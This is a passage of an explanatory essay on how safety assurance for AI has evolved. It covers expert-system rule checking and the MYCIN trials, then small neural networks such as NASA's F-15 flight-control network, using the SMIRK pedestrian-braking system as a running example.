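# Why safety assurance for deep learning differs from assurance of earlier AI systems

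## What safety assurance requires, and the three kinds of AI it has faced

Safety assurance means using evidence and argument to justify the claim that a system will not cause specified harms, or will cause them only at a stated low rate. Engineers do this for flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, and regulators rely on it when they decide whether to allow a product into service. The acceptable rate depends on the product. For a failure that would bring down an airliner, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the limit at about one in a billion flight hours. The United Nations regulation on automated driving requires automated cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

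For decades, researchers have tried to apply the same kind of assurance to artificial intelligence. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviews work published since 1985. Until the early 1990s, most of that work dealt with expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from explicit if-then rules. By the 2010s, researchers had turned to systems that learn their behaviour from data, especially deep neural networks.

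Researchers disagree about whether deep networks need a different kind of assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assurance of critical systems has always rested on near-complete understanding of how the system works, and that nobody can have such understanding of a system built by machine learning. *Three Reasons Why* (Fang and Johnson, 2019) agrees that machine learning brings new problems but adds that many of the problems are old. It cites a report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), which explored the difficulties of assuring rule-based AI, and considers many of those difficulties still unresolved. Knowing what the established methods require helps to distinguish the new problems from the old.

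### The basic terms, in one example

SMIRK, a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, is a convenient example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, who built it, published the whole safety argument for its machine-learning part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software computes the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if the car and object keep moving as they are. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the car brakes at full power.

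A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. SMIRK has two. It may miss a pedestrian, which can kill, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as less severe but much harder to control, since a driver has no chance to counteract an emergency stop. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but causes more ghost braking.

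Fault and failure have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. A broken radar cable is a fault, and the resulting loss of the radar signal is a failure. But SMIRK could also hit someone even if every cable is sound and all the code runs as written, because the network did not find the person in the image. The regulation separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers harm without any system fault, and gives missed detection as an example of the latter. The distinction matters for learned systems because a condition is abnormal only relative to a norm, and engineers do not specify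 what each number inside a trained network should be.

Safety claims hold only under stated conditions, which together form the system's operational design domain. SMIRK's domain covers only single-lane asphalt roads in open country, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could produce a complete safety argument.

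Verification checks each product of development against its specification, while validation checks the finished system against the needs of its users and setting. Some authors also use "validation" for checking that the requirements themselves are right. One of SMIRK's specifications is that the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. To verify this requirement, engineers who had not helped build the network tested it on simulated people absent from its training data, including a child and a construction worker. Validation must check whether a braking system that meets the requirement would protect real pedestrians on a real country road, which can't be determined by counting the images the detector gets right.

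An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument in which a top-level claim rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results, analyses and inspection records. SMIRK's top-level requirement is that the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" becomes a claim that the detector finds pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to impact, and the "only if" becomes a claim that the system rejects false detections that do not resemble its training data. Numerical targets make these claims measurable, and tests check whether the system meets them. The case required 34 separate items of evidence and supporting argument, even though it covered only one component on an empty road.

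### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Once engineers have established that meeting their requirements would make the system safe, three verification tasks remain, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. The first, intent, is to show that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The second, correctness, is to show that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. The third, innocuity, is to show that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

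The scheme, called Overarching Properties, comes from civil aviation. A working group that grew out of US Federal Aviation Administration workshops published it in 2019. Daw and Holloway insist in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that it contains no new principle. Standards in most safety-critical industries had long required that a product have a proper specification, do everything in it, and do nothing it is not supposed to do.

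Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* defines functional correctness by relating a program to its specification. Let ψ describe the conditions before a program S runs, and φ the required result. S is functionally correct if, whenever it runs with ψ true, it ends in a state where φ is true. For the brake, ψ might be "a pedestrian is in the car's path, less than four seconds away" and φ "the brakes are on". A precise φ also defines undesired behaviour as any end state in which φ is false.

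Each task assumes that somebody understands the system, but what they must understand differs by task. For intent, they must understand the system's purpose and surroundings well enough to write φ down and defend it. SMIRK shows how hard this can be. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, and then confirmed by trial that SMIRK could reach it. They did not derive the figure from an acceptable number of injuries, as a strict demonstration of intent would require.

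Establishing correctness requires knowing how the system works. The relation must hold for every starting state that satisfies ψ, including states nobody has tested, and testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need. In ordinary software, engineers establish what testing cannot by reasoning about the program. For example, they can show that one branch handles stationary objects, another handles moving objects, and no other case exists. When Bloomfield and Rushby write that a property "must be shown" to hold, they mean that someone must state and justify the reasons why it holds.

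To show innocuity, an engineer needs to know what each part of the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs only the trigonometric functions from a software library. The installation includes the whole library, so someone has to show that the other functions do no damage. This is feasible because the engineer can tell which functions the program needs. Conventional development deliberately records the purpose of each part by tracing every design step back to a requirement or a safety analysis. A trained network has no comparable record, because none of its weights corresponds to a particular requirement.

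A neural network can still meet at least one of the three. Daw and Holloway report a case study of a small network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The assessors could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they doubted that the data represented real use, but they did establish innocuity. Perhaps a monitor can be harmless regardless of how it works internally if its readings have limited consequences. Proposals to surround a network with conventional guards, which check its output and can override it, rest on the same idea. This reasoning is less reassuring when a car depends on the network's output to stop.

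### How each kind of AI reaches an output

An expert system holds its knowledge as if-then rules, which engineers usually obtain from human specialists. A braking system might have two rules. The first classifies an object as a pedestrian if it is upright, between half a metre and two metres tall, and slower than 15 km/h. The second applies the brakes if a pedestrian is in the car's path and the time to collision is under four seconds. A separate program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the known facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new follows. Anyone who doubts an output can list the rules that produced it and dispute them with their author. Assurance was still not easy, because rules that look reasonable individually can contradict each other or leave gaps. But the vocabulary of conventional software still applied. *Approaches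 to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, used the usual definitions of verification and validation for such programs and attributed the main difficulty to how people developed them.

A small neural network replaces rules with arithmetic. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the sum, giving the output g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and constants are the network's parameters. For example, a network might set braking force from four measurements (speed, distance to the obstacle, road grip and slope) using ten intermediate nodes and one output node. It would have 4 × 10 + 10 parameters in the first layer and 10 + 1 in the second, or 61 in all. Training starts from initial values for these parameters, runs examples with known answers through the network, and adjusts the parameters step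 by step to reduce the error.

Nobody wrote the 61 numbers, and none of them means much by itself, but an engineer chose the four inputs, each a physical quantity with a unit. The engineer also knows roughly what the answer should be, since a car at speed v must slow at a rate of v²/2d to stop within distance d. The network approximates a function that people already understand, so they can measure its error. Goodloe makes this point about ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write a usable specification for a network that does the same job.

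A deep network has many layers and usually takes raw data as its input. SMIRK's detector, an unmodified copy of the open-source YOLOv5s, passes a camera image through 191 layers. The early layers extract features, the visual patterns the network uses to tell a person from a road. Later layers combine features at several scales, and the last ones produce boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. The team chose the architecture, the training data and the score above which a detection counts (0.448, set to keep false detections rare). Training on staged scenes with three simulated adults set the network's roughly 7.5 million parameters, which determine the features. Internal features learned this way, rather than chosen by an engineer, are called a learned representation.

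SMIRK's second network, which checks for unfamiliar images, is a clear example of a learned representation. It compresses each image into at most 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike those in training. The engineers chose how many numbers there would be, but not what each would represent.

Why accept this at all? Fang and Johnson answer with a comparison between two warehouse vehicles. The older kind follows a magnetic strip, and its sensor responds to the strip directly. If S is the true state of the world, X the sensor and Ŝ(X) its reading, then Ŝ(X) + ε = S, where ε is an error that engineers can bound by testing the sensor. The newer kind works among people, and no sensor responds to "a person". A camera delivers colour values, so a further function F has to turn those values into a verdict:

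F(Ŝ(X)) + ε_F = S

Here ε_F is the error that the processing adds to any error already in the reading. F is hard to write by hand, so developers train a network to approximate it. But the trained F is sensitive to the data, the sensor and the model's parameters, and engineers can no longer break down a safety requirement on the vehicle into requirements they can test part by part.

The table compares the three kinds of AI. Its first two rows use the made-up examples above to show what can be counted, not typical sizes. Working expert systems had many more than two rules, and a control network would often have more than 61 parameters.

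| System | What fixes its behaviour | Inputs | Who chose the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rules (illustration) | 2 rules | 5 facts about object and car | The author of the rules |
| Braking-force network (illustration) | 61 parameters | 4 measurements | The engineer |
| SMIRK's pedestrian detector (Borg and colleagues) | About 7.5 million parameters | A camera image of 752 × 480, or 360,960, pixels | Training |
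| Deep networks in general (Bloomfield and Rushby) | Often millions, even billions, of weights | Camera images, lidar scans, text | Mostly training |

An engineer who spent one minute on each parameter would finish the braking-force network in about an hour. SMIRK's detector would take fourteen years of continuous work, even though it is small by current standards and was built to detect only a single pedestrian on an empty road.

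The systems in the table differ in size, in whether they learn their own representations, and in whether they are trained end to end. These changes need not occur together. A large network can use features that people chose, and a small one can learn its own. SMIRK has learned representations but is still modular, with a radar, a detector and a brake controller that exchange signals an engineer can read and test. In an end-to-end system, one jointly trained network maps sensor data directly to an action or a planned path, and there may be no intermediate signal an engineer can check to see whether the system has detected a pedestrian. Earlier assurance relied on people being able to write the specification, follow the mechanism and divide the system into parts. It therefore matters which of these assumptions fail because of size, which fail because of learned representations, and which fail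 only with end-to-end training.

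## Expert systems, 1970s to early 1990s: checking rules that people wrote

Expert systems are the easiest of the three kinds of AI to inspect because anyone can read their rules, but engineers who had to vouch for them in the 1980s still found them hard to trust. NASA was then interested in "intelligent cockpit aids", programs not yet built that would diagnose faults in flight or advise pilots on fuel and thrust. In his 1988 report for the agency, Rushby tried to establish what evidence could justify relying on such a program. Many of the obstacles he found resemble those that engineers now report for neural networks.

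### Programs without a specification

Most expert systems had no written specification to verify them against. Their builders questioned a specialist, wrote the answers as rules, tried the program on examples, and changed the rules when it got one wrong. Green and Keyes, whom Rushby quotes, described a vicious circle in which customers did not demand verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because no customer demanded it.

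Without a specification of the right answer, failures are also harder to notice, because almost any plausible output will pass. A wrong diagnosis may be discovered only at a patient's autopsy, or when mechanics take an engine apart.

Other critics doubted the rules themselves. The software engineer David Parnas argued that rules obtained by studying people are inconsistent and incomplete, and that adding a rule for each unhandled case makes a program's behaviour hard to predict. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, warned that designers might be unable to say what their system would do in situations they had not tested. Cooke and McDonald reported ample psychological evidence that people often cannot accurately describe how they reach their judgments, so an expert could sincerely give an engineer a rule that the expert did not follow.

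Similar inputs could also produce very different outputs. When the facts satisfied the conditions of several rules at once, the inference engine had to choose one, and a small change in the input, or even an irrelevant entry in the knowledge base, could alter the choice. The chosen rule then added new facts, which triggered other rules, so the difference between two nearly identical cases could grow. A correct result on one test case was therefore weak evidence that the system would handle similar cases correctly.

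Rushby recommended that testers look for this instability by slightly changing each test input and the confidence factors, the numbers that represent how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had varied its confidence factors in this way and found that the exact values made little difference, so not every system was unstable in this respect.

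### Setting a limit on bad performance

To deal with the missing specifications, Rushby proposed dividing an AI system's requirements into two kinds. Service requirements cover everything that does not call for expertise, such as input formats, processing speed and the explanations the system must offer. Engineers can write and test these as strictly as for any other software. Competency requirements cover the knowledge or skill itself, such as diagnosing a machine's faults as well as the factory's experts do, and may have to stay vague.

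He further divided competency requirements into desired and minimum ones. Desired requirements describe how well the system should perform, usually relative to human experts. Minimum requirements set the worst acceptable performance and have much in common with a safety specification.

His example is the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS), which planned how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. The desired competency is a near-optimal plan, but an optimal plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. The minimum competency is much easier to state. Crews sometimes drop heavy equipment by parachute, and the aircraft must stay in balance as they move the equipment through it and push it out. A separate program can take any AALPS plan, compute the centre of gravity at each stage of unloading, and reject the plan if the centre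 of gravity is ever outside its limits.

That check requires no knowledge of how AALPS found the plan, so minimum competency is a forerunner of the guards that engineers now put around neural networks. Rushby thought that guarantees of minimum competency might matter more than informal evidence of skill in determining whether anyone used AI for serious work.

The approach is less useful for classification. For example, if a program decides whether an approaching aircraft is friendly or hostile, its rules already contain everything its builders know about telling the two apart, so no independent definition of a correct answer exists. The builders can still add a partial definition. Rushby suggests that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked onto you must count as hostile, whatever the other indications. This would not help with a hostile aircraft that has not yet switched on its radar,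 and most of the task remains unspecified.

### Comparing the program with experts

Where nobody could specify the right answer, developers compared the program with people. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports one such comparison. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them.

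Raters judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings (65%), compared with 50 (62.5%) for the best human prescriber and 24 for the student. At least five of the eight raters accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the treatment the hospital had given. MYCIN's lead of two ratings does not show that it was better than the best specialist, but it does show that the program performed at about the specialists' level on these cases.

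A safety engineer would care more about whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism that turned out to be responsible, which the study also measured. MYCIN's drugs would have worked in all ten cases, while the student's would have failed in three. But ten cases provide little evidence about rare failures. A program that failed one patient in four would still get through ten randomly chosen cases about 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation and explained that the raters could not spare time for more. They also reported tests on several hundred other cases, so the blinded trial was not the only evidence for MYCIN.

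Limited testing can miss problems, as it did with R1, a program that configured VAX computers. The original plan was for twelve experts to examine 50 orders, then a fresh 50 every three weeks until the results were good enough. Instead, the developers used only the ten most recent orders in each round and declared R1 ready after five rounds. Many of those orders were trivial. Rushby reports that a year later, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them.

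He concluded that such trials were designed to show that a system could work well, not to find out how often it worked badly. He saw a quicker way to measure how often it worked badly, because an assessor who only has to spot implausible results can get through far more cases than one who must grade fairly good answers.

He also suggested testing expert systems against a simpler method, a weighted sum of a few measurements. Moninger and colleagues' study of hail forecasting compared an expert system with seven such sums, each fitted to imitate one human forecaster. On the 75 cases used to fit them, six of the seven did better than the expert system. On a larger set of 453 cases, the expert system came out slightly ahead, scoring 0.38 on a correlation measure of skill, against 0.36 for a weighted sum fitted to the actual severity of the hailstorms. If an expert system doesn't clearly outperform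 such a formula, its developers have many more rules to check for little gain in performance.

### Checking the rules against each other

Comparison with experts tests only the program's output. Because the rules were readable, assurers could also search them for mistakes without running the system. This was useful early in a project. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* notes that developers may be unable to run even simple tests until they have encoded much of the knowledge.

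Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote an early checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, and described it in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. ONCOCIN's rules followed a fixed format that software could analyse. The checker grouped the rules by the quantity they set, then built a table for each group with one row for every combination of the conditions in its rules.

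Suppose the rules for a drug dose depend on the white-cell count (normal, low or very low) and on whether the patient has had radiotherapy. A table of the possible combinations has six rows. If two rules give different doses for the same row, they conflict. If they give the same dose under the same conditions, one is redundant. If one rule covers every patient with a low count and another gives the same dose to those who have also had radiotherapy, the first rule subsumes the second. A row that no rule covers suggests a missing rule.

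The last inference holds only if every combination needs a rule, and some may never occur in practice. The method also becomes laborious as the number of conditions grows, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 rows.

CHECK, a program developed at Lockheed, added to the list of problems. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* presents CHECK's algorithms as applicable to many rule-based systems, not just those built with Lockheed's tools. The table below lists the patterns used in CHECK's consistency checks, with made-up braking rules as examples.

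| Problem | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If x, then y. If x, then y and z. | If a pedestrian is ahead, brake. If a pedestrian is ahead, brake and sound the horn. |
| Conflict | If x, then y. If x, then not y. | If a pedestrian is ahead, brake. If a pedestrian is ahead, do not brake. |
| Subsumption | If x, then y. If x and z, then y. | If a pedestrian is ahead, brake. If a pedestrian is ahead and it is raining, brake. |
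| Unnecessary condition | If x and z, then y. If x and not z, then y. | If a pedestrian is ahead and the road is wet, brake. If a pedestrian is ahead and the road is not wet, brake. |
| Circularity | If x, then y. If y, then x. | If the path is blocked, a pedestrian is ahead. If a pedestrian is ahead, the path is blocked. |

CHECK also looked for gaps, flagging possible values that no rule covered, values that were not allowed, conclusions that nothing used, and conditions that could never be met. Not every warning meant a fault. For example, two redundant rules do no harm unless someone later corrects one and not the other.

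These tools had a serious limitation, because they looked for conflicts in pairs of rules. Rushby gives a set of five rules that defeats them, and four of the five are enough to show why:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

No two of these rules fit the pattern for a conflict. The last two have opposite conclusions, but their conditions differ. Yet if Q is true, the first rule gives A and the second gives B, so the third gives D and the fourth gives not-D. A reader could approve each rule individually without noticing the contradiction, because it arises only when all four are combined.

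Bellman and Walter's remedy, which Rushby restates in ordinary logic, is to trace each conclusion back to the inputs that can produce it. D follows from "P or Q", and not-D from "Q or R". If the rules are consistent, these two conditions can never both hold. Here both hold whenever Q is true, or when P and R are both true, so the rule set is inconsistent.

A similar calculation finds cases that no rule covers. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, the rules assign one of three values to a variable, depending on a yes-or-no condition and a whole number. If the three sets of conditions cover every case, joining them with "or" gives a formula that is always true. Rushby gave this formula to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. The proof failed because no rule applies when the yes-or-no condition is false and the number is 6. Somebody had probably written "less than 6" instead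 of "at most 6", and after that change the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds.

Even so, the builders of these tools had not defined precisely what they meant by consistency. Take the rules "if p, then q" and "if p and r, then not q". They are logically consistent, because both are true whenever p is false, but they are unacceptable to an engineer, because any case with both p and r yields q and not-q. Whether rules contradict each other therefore depends partly on how the inference engine uses them. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) developed a formal definition of consistency in *Formal verification of AI software*.

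How much reassurance should a clean report from a rule checker give? An experiment by Pearce, which compared two diagnostic systems for a satellite's power supply, bears on this. Engineers wrote the rules of one by hand. A program generated the rules of the other from a qualitative model of the electrical system, meaning a description of how the components affect one another without exact quantities. Rushby reports the results:

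| | Hand-written rules | Rules generated from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by an automatic checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The generated system also took half as long to develop. The comparison covered only fourteen simulated faults on one satellite, but it supports Rushby's suspicion of hand-written rule bases. He argued that if crude tools find problems in them so easily, deeper problems probably remain.

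*The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models* (Pearce, 1988) describes a program that simulated every component failure in a model of the satellite, and a learning algorithm that turned the results into diagnostic rules. The rules were 100% accurate on the model. Their accuracy on the satellite depended on whether the model matched the hardware, which engineers could investigate directly. Generating the rules automatically did not make them harder to assure, because engineers could inspect the model they came from.

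### A proof about grocery bags

Consistent rules can still be dangerous. To show directly that a rule base cannot cause a particular harm, Rushby used a toy expert system for packing groceries, taken from a textbook by Patrick Winston. He chose three of its rules, labelled B4, B8 and B12:

- B4 puts a large item into a bag that is empty or holds large items, provided the bag is not full.
- B8 does the same with medium items.
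- B12 puts a small item into any bag that is not full.

Winston had not defined "full", so Rushby had to. A bag is full when it contains 6 large items, 12 medium items, 24 small items, or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh at most 4 lb, while medium and small items weigh at most 2 lb. A bag may break at 30 lb, so the safety requirement is that every bag always weighs less than 30 lb.

The shop sells six products, so an order of r items has 6ʳ possible sequences. Orders of up to 100 items give about 8 × 10⁷⁷ cases, which is too many to test, so the proof uses induction. The starting state is safe because empty bags weigh nothing. The next step is to check whether applying any single rule when all bags are safe could make one unsafe. If no rule can, no sequence of rules can either, however long the order.

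B4 applies only if the bag holds at most five large items, which weigh no more than 5 × 4 = 20 lb. Adding another brings the bag to at most 24 lb, so B4 is safe. B8 applies only if the bag holds at most eleven medium items, which weigh no more than 22 lb. Adding another also brings the bag to at most 24 lb, so B8 is safe too.

B12 fails because a bag with fourteen small items may already weigh 28 lb, which is allowed, and still have room for more. A fifteenth item can bring it to 30 lb, and filling it to the limit of 24 small items could bring it to 48 lb. The shop needs stronger bags or an extra condition in B12.

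This proof is possible because the text of each rule gives the exact conditions under which it applies and the exact change it makes. Only the rules change the contents of a bag, so three arguments cover every possible order, and the work grows with the number of rules, not the number of orders. The rules and the safety requirement both refer to items and bags, so a few facts about weight connect them. When the proof fails, it fails at a particular rule, and the arithmetic suggests a repair.

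The proof still depends on the program that runs the rules. Rushby warned that inference engines often departed from strict logic for speed. Prolog, a language used for many AI programs, for example, omitted a check needed to make its deductions sound. Rushby also conceded that full proofs of correct behaviour might be feasible only for a small class of knowledge-based systems. A more realistic aim was to prove that a system met the minimum competency requirement, meaning that it could not go badly wrong.

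### What reached service

Few developers did this much. French, Culbert and Hamilton, in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, report a survey of expert-system projects at NASA, other government agencies and companies. Fewer than half had any documented requirements. More than 60% had particular trouble determining how much their tests covered, though follow-up interviews showed that many developers did not know about the techniques already available. Many were specialists in the subject matter with little programming experience. Part of the assurance problem was therefore a lack of ordinary engineering discipline.

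NASA's Bus Loss Smart System, a prototype mission-control tool, monitored the space shuttle's electrical equipment and alerted a flight controller to anomalies. Its developers tested it with simulated flights and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished once it passed them all. The system only assisted the controller, and few tools of this kind gained certification for mission control. French and colleagues helped its developers draft requirements, separating competency requirements from service requirements as Rushby had proposed, but their engagement ended before formal testing began. They also planned to assess prototypes for a space station against minimum competency requirements, but none reached that stage, mainly because the station's design had changed too much.

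MYCIN was also an advisory system. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as operational in a research setting and said routine clinical use would require further evaluation. Keeping a person in charge limits the danger, but perhaps less than it seems to. Rushby repeats the folklore that people either ignore a decision aid or follow it completely, which effectively puts it in control.

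Railways provide a counterexample. An interlocking is the equipment that prevents signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic one, ELEKTRA, in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes field experience with its two channels, which were deliberately designed differently. One channel issues commands with conventional software. The other, the safety bag, uses a rule-based program to check those commands against safety rules before they take effect. Rules suited this task because railway engineers had known which train movements conflict since long before computers, so the rules had a specification to meet. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports an installation controlling 188 points at a marshalling yard in Wels.

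Professionals still discouraged the use of AI that lacked such a specification. In October 2000, Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* summarised recommendations from members of a safety engineering mailing list. They advised designers to replace the AI component with something else. If the customer would not agree, designers should isolate the component or interlock it with non-AI components, and if neither was possible, they should withdraw from the project.

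### Old difficulties and readable rules

Parnas distinguished two meanings of AI: any program that does a job previously thought to need human intelligence, and a particular set of programming techniques. This distinction helps to show which difficulties predate deep learning. The lack of specifications comes mainly from the job rather than the technique. Nobody had a complete definition of a hostile aircraft or of the best treatment for meningitis, and writing the program as rules did not supply one. A neural network given the same job has the same problem.

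Expert systems could give erratic outputs because of the order in which the inference engine tried the rules, and engineers could investigate that cause. Rushby proposed a test mode in which the engine would follow every successful line of reasoning, not just the first, so that testers could see whether one input had several possible answers. Neural networks can also give very different outputs for similar inputs, but they have no rule order to examine. When designers failed to predict an expert system's behaviour, it was partly because its aims were unclear and partly because nobody had considered how some of its rules would interact.

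Because the rules were readable, assurers could check specific parts of the system. A tester could require that every rule fire at least once, or that each rule both fire and fail to fire, and know which rules each test case exercised. Assurers could trace a contradiction or gap to particular lines, and a specialist could say whether those lines were wrong. The system as a whole was harder to understand. Some rule bases had more than 5,000 rules, and maintainers struggled to foresee how a change in one place would affect the rest. Rushby compared rules to assembly language, the low-level code that instructs a machine but is poorly suited to human thought. For critical applications, he recommended abandoning rule-based systems whose rules had no causal model behind them, even though anyone could read the rules.

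## Small neural networks, 1990 to about 2010: bounding a known function

Engineers often knew exactly what a small neural network was supposed to compute, even though nobody could read the network the way a specialist reads a rule. In some of the main safety projects of this period, a network replaced a table of numbers that engineers already trusted, so they could check the network against the table.

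In aircraft fuel gauging, for example, software can work out how much fuel a tank holds from the height and tilt of the fuel's surface, traditionally by interpolating between nearby entries in a table. A table with four inputs and 100 values for each needs 100 million entries. The braking-force network described earlier also has four inputs, but only 61 parameters. Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* therefore describes small networks as ideal replacements for large tables. The developers of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks later also aimed to replace large tables.

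Other networks adjusted the controls of damaged aircraft or advised operators. A few, such as ALVINN, which steered a vehicle from camera images, had less well-defined tasks. Where safety was at stake, networks usually only gave advice. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly attribute this limit to the lack of any convincing safety argument. They cite Lisboa's 2001 review for the UK Health and Safety Executive, which covers a range of uses, including medicine, process control and defence.

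Developers could make networks more accurate on test data, for example by combining several networks built by different methods. But a lower average error does not show that the remaining errors are harmless. The British defence standard for safety-related software called for arguments from analysis as well as from testing, and networks were difficult to analyse because their behaviour was spread across all their weights.

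### What a safety case would have to show

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for using a network in a safety-critical role:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it whose hazards engineers have identified and controlled.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning never spoils an answer that was previously right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set.
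- It does not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

They considered tolerance of faulty inputs optional in some applications. The ban on hazardous outputs resembles Rushby's minimum competency, because an output monitor can enforce the ban without computing the best answer.

Kurd and Kelly thought that showing a network computes the right function would require looking inside it. Rule extraction was the best-known way to try. Some extraction methods examine individual nodes and weights, while others infer rules by feeding inputs to the whole network and observing its outputs.

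For example, suppose a node has three yes-or-no inputs: "a pedestrian is in the path" (weight 4), "the road is wet" (weight 2) and "the car is going fast" (weight 2). It switches on when the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 5. The pedestrian input alone gives only 4, as do the other two together. The node therefore switches on exactly when a pedestrian is in the path and either the road is wet or the car is going fast, which is a rule an expert could read and dispute.

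Rules are harder to extract from a network when its inputs vary continuously and many nodes contribute to each output. The rules may be numerous, which brings back the problems of large rule bases, or they may only approximate the network. If they are approximate, a lack of contradictions among them does not guarantee safety, because the car still runs the network.

The alternative was to build networks that were easier to analyse. Kurd and Kelly complained that ordinary networks "scatter their functional behaviour around its weights in incomprehensible fashion". They suggested modular networks, whose parts might correspond to functions an engineer could describe, and proposed allowing learning during development but not after deployment. Such constraints could remove the flexibility that made a network attractive. Kurd and Kelly gave criteria for what a safety case would need to establish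 but left the detailed supporting arguments for future work, so they did not show that anyone could meet the criteria.

### The F-15's pre-trained network

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System shows what assurers could check in practice. NASA developed it for a heavily modified F-15 fighter to help pilots land damaged aircraft. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) reports that major flight-control failures on at least ten aircraft had killed more than 1,100 people over the previous thirty years.

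A flight controller needs an estimate of how the aircraft will respond to its commands. Engineers describe this response with stability and control derivatives, which measure how the forces and turning moments on an aircraft change with, for example, the rudder's position. Damage changes these derivatives. In NASA's first design, a pre-trained network supplied the derivatives of the healthy aircraft, while other software estimated the current ones from sensor readings. A second network learned the difference between the two sets during flight and passed corrections to the controller.

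The pre-trained network had eight inputs: speed, altitude, angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air), sideslip, and the positions of four kinds of control surface. It consisted of small networks, each with three to five of these inputs and one or two hidden layers. Engineers used their knowledge of aerodynamics to choose which inputs each derivative needed. The specification lists 44 outputs, although Mackall and colleagues elsewhere describe a flight-tested version that approximated 26 coefficients. The program had to run about 40 times a second and fit in less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory.

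The specification also limited the largest error in any derivative to about 15% of that derivative's range, and the typical (root-mean-square) error had to stay below about 5%. Engineers could measure both errors because wind-tunnel data and a detailed simulation provided the correct values.

Mackall and colleagues recommended fixing the weights after training and checking that loading the network into the aircraft had not changed them. The same input would then always give the same output. They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, using 100 training examples per weight for an error of 1%. By that rule, SMIRK's pedestrian detector, with its 7.5 million parameters, would need 750 million training images.

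Next, engineers had to test the network between its training points, where it might have learned an unexpected bump. The training data for one coefficient included sideslip angles of 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees, so the test data used 6.25 and 8.75 degrees. At one speed and angle of attack, the coefficient is 0.00093 at 5 degrees and −0.001758 at 7.5 degrees. The test value at 6.25 degrees is −0.000415, almost exactly the average of the two. The test could therefore show whether the network followed a straight line between neighbouring entries, but it could not show whether the real aircraft's coefficient also did.

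Engineers also checked whether each output was within its valid range and could clip any value outside it. They clipped the inputs too, treating any altitude below 5,000 feet as 5,000 feet and any speed above Mach 1.6 as Mach 1.6. To look for sudden jumps in the output, they used sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changed.

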